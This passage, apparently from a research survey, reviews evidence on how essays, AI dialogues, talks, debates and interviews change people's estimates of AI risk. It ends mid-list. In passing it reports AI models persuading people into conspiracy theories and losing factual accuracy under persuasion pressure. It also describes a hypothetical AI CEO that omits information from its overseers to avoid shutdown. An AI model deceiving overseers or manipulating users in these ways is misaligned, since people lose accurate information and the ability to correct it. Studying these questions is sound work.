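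The most relevant of these experiments to written argument is Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, which randomly assigned people to read one of five op-eds or none. Readers moved about half a point toward the op-ed's position on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, this is equivalent to agreement with a policy rising from 50% to roughly 65%, among both Democrats and Republicans. That is a lot for one short article. But the readers hardly changed their views on other issues, so an essay that persuades someone of one step in the argument for AI risk may leave their views on the other steps unchanged.

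Persuasion of this kind does not bring two sides together, because if an op-ed moves supporters and opponents half a point in the same direction, the gap between them stays the same. They would converge if each side read mainly the other's best material, but few people choose their reading that way.

Parallel movement in probabilities could mean that everyone shifts by the same number of percentage points or that everyone's odds change by the same factor. Agreement scales cannot show which is closer to what happens. If everyone's odds change by the same factor, an essay that raised both a skeptic's 1% and a concerned reader's 25% would widen the gap between them in percentage points.

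When only one side of a disagreement is misinformed, teaching that side can narrow the gap, though someone must first know which side is wrong. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), researchers gave an intensive training on how American elections work to randomly chosen members of a group of 871 Republicans just before the 2024 election. The training raised their belief in the integrity of elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, far more than brief corrections usually do.

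### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized this in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the participant's own reasons, in a conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

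Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study and 12.3 points more in another. In the first study, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. The researchers contacted these participants again after 10 days and two months and found no significant return to the old belief. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by about 6 points.

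Those figures come from the original analysis, which had errors, but the main finding looks safe. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026, covering 2,044 believers, and still report a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. Nyhan, who co-wrote the original backfire study, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

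In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people gave way because they trust a machine to be neutral. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". The label made no detectable difference. Of those told "expert", 45% later wrote about their partner as if it were human, and 21% suspected an AI. Conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points, but other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by only 5.

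Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then removed one element of the conversation at a time. Study 1 had 1,290 participants and Study 2 had 903.

| Study | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
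| 1 | Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| 1 | No facts or counterarguments | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts and counterarguments was clearly worse in Study 1. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. The instruction for this version removed evidence, citations and reasoning together, so the study doesn't show which of them mattered.

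The other comparisons in Study 1 could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the whole effect, so smaller losses could have gone unnoticed. The result for length is firmer than this limit suggests, because the shorter replies were plausibly between 1.5 points less persuasive and 6.9 points more persuasive than the standard ones.

In Study 2, the standard dialogue lowered average belief from 80.5% to 65.9%, which cuts the odds roughly in half. As a rough comparison, an argument against AI catastrophe that also halved the odds would lower someone's estimate of its probability from 10% to about 5%, a considerable change that would still leave them worried.

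### What this implies for long essays

Much of the argument about AI risk appears in essays many thousands of words long. In Study 1, the AI wrote about 1,200 words in the standard conversations and about 590 in the short ones, so length in itself does not seem to persuade. Writers also do not need to hide what they want readers to believe.

A different problem with essays is that the writer cannot ask readers what they believe and why. The single message in Study 2 had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, but the AI had written it to answer one person's stated reasons. *Just the Facts* did not test the same evidence in an untailored message. Other results on untailored text are mixed. The op-eds shifted their readers' views, but in a much larger experiment on British political issues, described in Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a fixed 200-word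 statement had little effect compared with a ten-minute conversation.

The best argument for a long essay is probably that it answers many objections, so each reader may find an answer to the one holding her back. That helps only if she reads far enough to reach it. A writer who knows his audience could do better by asking a few skeptics for their reasons and answering those.

### Which arguments win on a forum

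On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, posters explain an opinion in at least 500 characters, ask strangers to change their minds, and award a "delta" to any reply that does. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) analyzed more than 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015 and found that most posters awarded no delta.

In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, and the same pattern held among newcomers to the forum. Some back-and-forth between challenger and poster was associated with success, but long exchanges rarely worked. Challengers who replied five times to the same poster succeeded about once in 3,000 attempts, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times succeeded. Long exchanges may fail because repetition annoys people, or because only stubborn people are left after five rounds.

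Posters were also more likely to change their view when more people challenged them. This seems to be because they heard a wider variety of arguments, since several people making the same argument were less persuasive than one person making it alone. This supports the idea that different readers need different arguments.

When Tan and colleagues compared pairs of similar replies to the same post, the best predictor of which reply changed the poster's mind was a vocabulary unlike the poster's. One explanation is that winning replies brought up considerations the poster had not thought of. Links to evidence also predicted success, while intense language predicted failure, which fits the case for receptive wording. But predictions based on such features identified the winning reply only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions of which posters would change their minds at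 all were barely better than chance.

The forum is an unusually favorable place to find persuasion, since everyone who posts has agreed to be open to it. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these patterns are causal. A delta shows that a view changed, but not by how much.

### AI persuaders and human ones

If people are persuaded by evidence aimed at them in particular, AI systems should be good at persuasion, because they can draw on far more information than any human debater. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another person for a ten-minute debate on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms, and assigned the sides at random. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education and politics.

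With that information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human debater without it of getting an opponent to agree more with its side. When GPT-4 lacked the information, its advantage was 22%, which could easily be chance. Humans who received the information did no better than humans who didn't. GPT-4 also wrote less than the human debaters and used more logic and facts, while they used more stories and expressions of support.

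In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move closer to the side they had been told to argue. Salvi and colleagues call this a backfire reaction, but participants may have persuaded themselves by spending ten minutes making the case for that side, which would happen however good the opponent was. People who debate AI risk in public can expect the same effect on their own opinions.

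Later work is less encouraging about persuasive AI. In the experiment that Investor.bg describes, which covered 19 AI models and nearly 80,000 people, one model's factual accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told the models to provide a lot of information. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and found that AI can talk people into such theories as well as out of them. People respond to what looks like evidence, and they often cannot check it during the conversation. So if an AI or a well-prepared human changes an audience's estimate of AI risk, that change alone is little evidence of whether the new estimate is better.

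### Judging arguments and producing them

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) explains some of this pattern. They argue that reasoning evolved for use in arguments, so that people could convince others and avoid being misled by them. If they are right, people will be lazy and one-sided when they produce reasons for their own views, but more careful when they judge other people's reasons.

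In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked participants to solve logic problems and give their reasons. The researchers later showed them some of their own reasons as if another participant had written them. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, someone who thinks about AI risk alone will mostly gather support for what she already believes, and will catch more of her mistakes by arguing with a critic. The death-penalty students don't fit the theory easily, because they were judging other people's work and still did it unfairly. The theory can explain this if people who dislike a conclusion start producing rebuttals instead of judging. But then it gives the least reason to expect argument to help where both sides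 already have strong opinions, as they do about AI.

### Why AI risk may be different

A logic problem has a right answer that a good argument can demonstrate. Many conspiracy theories also make claims that people can check. Someone who thinks the waving flag proves that the moon landing was fake can learn that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. Few checkable facts could resolve the dispute about AI catastrophe in the same way. People can check whether a system broke out of its test environment, but a skeptic can accept that it did and still deny that the escape is strong evidence of extinction risk.

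The participants also differ. Many conspiracy believers had probably never heard a well-informed answer to their particular reasons, while AI researchers and forecasters have often heard the other side's case and found it unconvincing. *Just the Facts* provides a little evidence on this. People who said they had heard many counterarguments before changed their beliefs about as much as anyone else, but those who had found the earlier counterarguments weak changed theirs less.

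The op-ed experiments are probably a better guide to AI risk than the conspiracy dialogues, because they dealt with policy questions that no single fact could settle and used fixed texts written for a general audience. An essay on AI risk with the same effect would noticeably shift its readers' views for at least a month, but the gap between concerned and skeptical readers would stay about the same.

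## How talks, books and staged debates move lay audiences

A few studies have measured people's estimates of AI risk before and after a talk, an article or a debate. Most found a small average rise, about what we would expect from the op-ed experiments. Only one study, from 2016, followed up with its participants weeks later.

### A book talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarized the book's case in about 13 minutes, discussed it with Kestin for 35, and then took questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may better understand what people want.

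Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same questions before and after. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies keep developing it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

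The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and it is a better measure of the change because the median could only move a whole range at a time. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer twice.

How far people moved depended on how much they had heard about the topic before:

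| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(The one remaining person had heard nothing at all before, and moved up.)

It makes sense that newcomers moved most, because someone who already knows Soares's arguments has ideally taken them into account. Hearing them again should not change her estimate, and an unchanged estimate does not mean she is stubborn. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and people whose views had just shifted may have remembered knowing less than they did. The experts' downward movement comes from two people and could easily be chance. Field, who gave short readings to people who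 work on AI, is a better source on how experts react.

Newcomers and people who knew the subject well had arrived with similar estimates. By the end of the evening the newcomers tended to give higher ones, so the event seems to have created a disagreement between them. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale.

### What 512 to 1 means

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 512:1 for the people who had heard a little about AI risk. Nine of these 15 changed their answer, and all nine moved up. If people who change their answer are equally likely to go either way, the chance of nine upward moves out of nine is 1 in 512. Kestin and Soares compare this with the hypothesis that fits the data best, which is that anyone who moves is certain to move up. That hypothesis gives the result a probability of 1:

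likelihood ratio = 1 / 0.5⁹ = 2⁹ = 512

The same method gives 3,734:1 for the whole audience. Of the 35 people who moved, 29 went up, so the best-fitting hypothesis is that each had a 29 in 35 chance of going up.

These ratios are too high because they rely on a hypothesis chosen after seeing the result. Suppose the hypothesis had instead been set beforehand, with every chance of an upward move from 0 to 100% considered equally likely. Nine out of nine would then have had a probability of 1 in 10, and the ratio would fall from 512 to about 51. For the whole audience, it would fall from 3,734 to about 590. Both ratios are still high, so the upward movement was almost certainly not random.

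Few people would have expected the rise to be random, though. It is harder to tell whether Soares's arguments changed people's minds or the rise was a demand effect, in which people give the answers they think the speaker wants. Both explanations predict that nearly everyone who moves will move up, so the direction of the changes is almost no evidence for one over the other. The polling was anonymous, which probably reduced the pressure to please the speaker but, as Kestin and Soares admit, could not remove it. Polling a second audience that heard an equally committed skeptic would have helped to measure that pressure.

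Forty people answered only the first survey, and their missing answers could also change the result. If none of them changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33% to 22%, and the average rise falls from about 6 points to about 4. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the newcomers' 12-point rise may have faded within a week. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so someone with no stake in the book should repeat it with a different speaker.

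### Books and long essays

Nobody seems to have measured how reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* changes people's views. The Harvard study is the only measurement tied to the book, and it used a short summary followed by live questioning, which may affect people quite differently from reading the book alone over a few evenings. A proper test would be fairly cheap, since researchers would only have to randomly give people either this book or one on another subject.

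The closest thing to such a study is Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), in which the blogger Scott Alexander assigned readers one of five long essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI is risky, and the fifth was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation. Average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

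Alexander found no clear difference between the four essays, even though one was about a fifth as long as the others. People who knew only a little about AI risk moved by 0.8 points. That fits the pattern at Harvard, but the difference from the average could be noise.

He also asked about separate steps in the argument. Belief that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and belief that it would then defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. Belief in most of the other steps rose by similarly small amounts, although the essays emphasized different steps. Readers may have raised their answers because they had become more worried in general, without judging each step separately. The op-ed readers, by contrast, hardly changed their views on other issues, but the steps in the case for AI risk are much more closely related than separate political issues.

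The respondents were fans of Alexander's blog, and only about 2% of them had never heard of the debate about AI risk. Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 2,347 took the second. One commenter pointed out that readers could tell which essays were trying to persuade them and might have gone along out of politeness. Alexander replied that half the sample had no earlier rating to raise, and that they answered much like the rest. This only partly answers the objection, because a polite reader can give a high rating without remembering an earlier one. Even so, ten years later the study is still the best-designed test of long writing about AI risk on a general readership.

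### Articles, videos and short arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more awareness of such risks, has tested the effect of ordinary news items. Its *Paper Summary* describes a study in which 500 American and Dutch adults each read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, an increase in the odds by a factor of roughly 1.6, compared with about 1.3 at Harvard. In April 2023 the group repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, and average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Neither study had a comparison group or a follow-up.

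The Observatory's results don't fit very well with its suggestion that items from trusted outlets persuade people more. Yudkowsky's article in Time calling for AI development to be shut down had the largest effect, at 11 points, but another Time article had one of the two smallest, at about 4. Only 50 people saw each item, so these differences may not mean much either way.

A small poll by AI Impacts shows why a comparison group is important. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, researchers asked roughly 570 Americans for their probability of extinction or substantial disempowerment before and after showing them one short argument. In the main round of 500 people, 20% moved up, 15% moved down and 65% did not change. The average rise was about 1.3 points.

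One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but overall the answers to it looked much like the answers to the real arguments. At least some of the change in estimates in this poll therefore had nothing to do with the arguments' content, and the same could be true of the Observatory's studies. The poll was casual, and AI Impacts warns that nobody checked the data carefully. Its arguments were also much shorter than a news article, so a real article may still do better than a decoy of the same length.

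In an early round of the poll, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. If this holds up in larger samples, studies that show people only one side overstate how much the same material would persuade people in public, where critics answer it. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them.

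The argument from expert opinion, that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, did worst of the real arguments. Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. One commenter on the results guessed that people's first answers were higher than what they really believed, and that the 5% figure then pulled them down. If so, campaigners who quote a figure like this to alarm the public may reassure some people instead.

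The measured effect also depends on how researchers ask about it. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned than before. AI Impacts compared each person's answers from before and after seeing its materials, and found that only 20% gave a higher answer the second time. The materials and questions differed, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in effect. But asking people whether they have just become more concerned encourages them to say yes, and they have no earlier answer to contradict.

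### Extinction and present harms

Some critics accept that warnings about extinction persuade people, but argue that this draws public attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing.

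The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and by 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The texts were very different but had roughly similar effects: the 0.28-point rise was 7% of the scale's range, compared with about 8% for the op-eds and about 6% for Alexander's essays.

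Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. The best evidence for the critics came from the second study, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. The difference was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and just missed significance after correction. The larger third study found a slight change in the opposite direction, and every group in that study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

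Hoes and Gilardi do not report a follow-up, and five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage. The critics may also be more worried about governments and funders than about the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and notes that the experiments do not show what happens to regulation, funding and the choice of which experts to consult.

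In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, campaigners who want public pressure for regulation argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that talk of extinction has not led to lasting mobilization (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). They base this on polling and a message test with 1,063 people. They may be right about what gets people to act, but someone who now worries about her job has not necessarily changed her estimate of the chance of extinction.

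### Audience votes at debates

At many staged debates the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains the most votes wins. The best-known one on AI took place in June 2023 in the Canadian series Munk Debates. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them.

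Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark at the start, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The final tally was 64% to 36%, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists as a 3-point win for the skeptics. But the voting system broke down at the end of the evening, and the organizers had to collect the second vote by email. The first result they showed was 61% to 39%. The 3-point change could easily come from a difference in who replied.

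A summary on the website of Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing to the skeptics, and the vote totals don't show how many people changed sides. Even if exactly the same people voted both times, the share who switched could be anywhere from 3%, if they all moved to the skeptics, to 69%, if 36% moved to the skeptics and 33% moved away from them. A small swing may mean that nobody was persuaded, or that both teams persuaded similar numbers of people.

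Scoring by the swing also gives partisans a reason to misreport their first vote. Someone who wants the skeptics to win can vote for the concerned side at the start and switch to the skeptics at the end. In an audience of 1,000, 30 such people could produce the Munk result. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would not show up in the totals.

Undecided voters can make a debate look far more persuasive than it was. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* reports on an older New York debate over the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence", which was about hype more than extinction. Support in the hall rose from 30% to 59%, opposition fell from 41% to 30%, and the undecided fell from 29% to 11%. This could have happened without anyone switching sides, if every undecided person had joined the supporters and 11% of the audience had gone from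 opposed to undecided. Only 144 online viewers took a side, and 60% of them opposed the motion.

The motion may also combine more than one question. In November 2023 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe debated whether AI threatens humanity's survival in a way "that must be actively addressed", according to The Soho Forum's *Susan Schneider vs. Jobst Landgrebe* (2023). Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* adds "by government" to the end of the motion. A voter who thinks the threat is real but distrusts regulators could vote against that version, and could change her vote during the evening without changing her estimate of the risk.

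Organizers could fix much of this by asking each person for a probability before and after the debate, linking the two answers, and publishing how many people moved in each direction. The podcast The Diary of a CEO asked the speakers for probabilities in a September 2026 debate. Infobae's *Uno cree que la IA nos va a extinguir* (2026) reports that the technology critic Ed Zitron began at zero and ended more than two hours later at 1%. But by then he was thinking of human error with chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, not machines with a will of their own, so he may have been answering a different question. Andrew McAfee of MIT said his estimate had not moved from approximately zero, though he had conceded that OpenAI did a terrible job of containing its agents that summer and that he had underestimated AI's progress for years.

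Some people who argue publicly about AI have little faith in staged debates. In October 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate, saying that such events seem confrontational and are not aimed at finding the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agrees, but says he proposed the debate because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonorable.

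## How AI researchers respond to arguments for risk

People who worry about AI risk often say that most skeptical researchers have never properly engaged with the arguments and would change their minds if they did. If this unfamiliarity hypothesis is right, researchers who know the arguments should be more worried than those who don't, and skeptics should become more worried after hearing the arguments explained. The Harvard talk gives the hypothesis some support, since newcomers' estimates rose most, but its audience was not a sample of AI researchers.

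### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates of Stanford interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and the other five on recommendation. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so it should not have attracted mainly people who already cared about the subject. But Gates estimated that fewer than 5% of the conference authors accepted, and those who did were probably friendlier and more talkative than their colleagues.

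Gates asked each researcher whether AI capable of doing every human job would ever arrive, and then presented two arguments. The first was the alignment problem, that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. The second was instrumental convergence, that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut off. Gates illustrated both with an AI chief executive that has to maximize profit. The people who can shut it down want only a one-page memo before they approve a plan. If its plans keep failing because they shut it down, it can do better by leaving things out of the memo.

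Just over half of the researchers who responded to each argument called it valid at some point in the conversation: 55 of 95 for the alignment argument and 55 of 91 for the shutdown argument. These counts are generous because they include people who also called the argument invalid at another point.

In the interviews, researchers who had already heard of AI alignment were slightly more likely to accept the alignment argument, as the hypothesis predicts. About 57 of the researchers had never heard of alignment, and 30 of them (53%) accepted the argument when Gates explained it. Of the 39 or so who had heard of alignment, about 25 (64%) accepted the argument. Many in both groups were unconvinced even after a well-informed person had explained it to them individually.

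Some of the unconvinced researchers thought that engineers would solve alignment in the normal course of development or catch problems in testing. Others said that nobody would give a powerful system an objective that led to dangerous behavior, or that human oversight would stop it. A few pointed out that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another. These objections may be wrong, but people who raise them have understood the argument well enough to reject one of its premises.

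Researchers can also accept the argument without expecting a catastrophe. Seventeen said they worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large risks were more dangerous. Gates did not ask for a probability of catastrophe in the main questions, so the interviews cannot show whether anyone's estimate changed.

### What the 51% can show

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, leaving out 11 who had already agreed to share their transcripts. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 82 (95%) replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new action at work.

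With so few people missing, dropout could hardly have changed the result. The weak point is that researchers were asked only whether the interview had a lasting effect, not what the effect was. Those who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the rest (about 60%). Some of those who said yes may have started to take the argument seriously after resisting it in the interview. Others may have found the subject interesting but still thought the argument was wrong, or become surer of their objections. Gates admits it is hard to know what the lasting effect was, although comments from some interviewees suggested that it meant something to them.

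A demand effect is also likely, because the person asking had made the case. In a separate post, *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suggests that being noticeably friendly, knowing the arguments fairly well and having a position at Stanford probably helped. The same qualities make it harder to tell an interviewer that the conversation had no effect. Gates also had no comparison group, and many researchers might feel affected by an hour's conversation about the future of their field, whatever the interviewer argued.

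Some of the better evidence of change comes from the conversations themselves. Thirty researchers said at some point that AI able to do every human job would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates checked four of these nine and found that each had said "never" first. The change matters because researchers seem unlikely to worry about such AI unless they expect it to arrive at some point. Still, four of the nine put it more than 200 years away, which gives little reason for alarm.

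Gates also asked 58 of the 97 interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. However, Gates tended to skip people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the 39 people Gates didn't ask had changed their minds, the share would fall to 25%. Those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), so their answers were at least consistent over time.

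The unfamiliarity hypothesis predicts that these effects are largest among researchers who had not heard of AI safety. Gates could not tell whether they were, and said only "maybe." Neither when researchers expected advanced AI nor whether they accepted the arguments helped predict who would report an effect.

### Texts that researchers like

Researchers might also reject the case for AI risk because they have only seen it presented in a way that puts them off. Gates and Collin Burns looked into this in a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, in which about 28 randomly selected authors from machine-learning conferences rated eight introductory texts and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

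The readers preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers. Their favorite was a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change qualitatively as they grow. It was followed by a talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay in which Sam Bowman urges fellow natural language processing researchers to engage with safety. Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last, although both are popular among people who already worry about AI risk. In their comments, readers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

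The exact ranking is not very reliable. Everyone saw the texts in the same order with the authors' names attached, so an early text could affect the ratings of later ones, and a famous name could raise a text's score. One commenter calculated that the gap between the top two texts on the liking question (5.7 against 5.4) could easily be due to chance.

A more basic limitation is that Gates and Burns did not ask how much each text changed readers' minds. Commenters noticed that the two least popular texts were probably the most direct about existential risk, while Steinhardt's series hardly mentions it. Researchers may therefore prefer texts that say little about existential risk. If so, their complaints about philosophy and speculation are partly objections to the conclusion, and giving them Steinhardt's series instead of Carlsmith's text would please more of them without making them more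 worried.

Gates's talk doesn't fit this explanation, because it discusses existential risk at length and still came second. In it, Gates reports what other machine-learning researchers said about the arguments, including their objections, which may have made the talk seem less like advocacy. Readers probably also knew that Gates was running the survey, though Gates thought most of them seemed happy to be critical.

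Another commenter questioned the project's assumption that the arguments are correct and only need better framing. After skimming the readers' comments, this person thought many readers already knew the basic case and did not believe it. That would count against the unfamiliarity hypothesis, but nobody has checked it systematically.

### Field's two clusters of belief

Field's survey, published in 2025, is the most direct attempt to link skepticism to unfamiliarity. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. They used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on common objections in 42 of Gates's interview transcripts.

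The answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who held the "tool" beliefs also tended to want general AI sooner.

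The clusters that Field calls distinct worldviews are patterns among beliefs and do not divide the respondents into two camps. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. The clusters may also look neater than they are, because the diagram of them includes only the five statements with the strongest correlations.

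### What the correlation with unfamiliarity shows

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four AI safety terms, and many did not know them. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either heard only the name or never heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, so the abstract understates how familiar the experts were with the term.

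Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

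The correlation would look the same if worry led people to read. Someone who already fears AI has more reason to look up instrumental convergence than someone who finds the idea silly. A third factor could also produce both the worry and the reading. For example, a researcher who expects human-level AI within ten years has more reason to worry about it and to study how to control it.

Safety researchers alone could account for most of the correlation. They know these terms because of their jobs, and they were much more worried than the others. On the statement that risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. There seem to have been only seven or eight of them, but if nearly all knew instrumental convergence well, they would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2 in the whole sample, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. Reporting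 the correlation without them would show whether this happened.

Knowing the term is also a poor measure of knowing the argument. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term describes. Many who agreed had evidently met the idea elsewhere or thought of it themselves.

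A skeptic could use the same kind of evidence to argue the opposite. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. By the same reasoning, their concern may come from not knowing enough about how AI systems work. Gates's interviews give little support to that idea, since researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities. But that is also only a correlation, and one of many that Gates examined.

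An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found hardly any link between familiarity with AI safety and support for giving safety research more priority. Respondents read a definition of AI safety, rated their familiarity with it, and said whether the field should prioritize safety research more. Those who were more familiar with AI safety wanted slightly more priority for it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

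### Four short readings

Field's survey also contained an experiment, which avoids these problems because chance decided who read what. Participants rated the nine statements, spent up to about five minutes on one of four randomly assigned readings, and then rated the statements again. Three of the readings warned about technology:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the dangers of misaligned AI
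- an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

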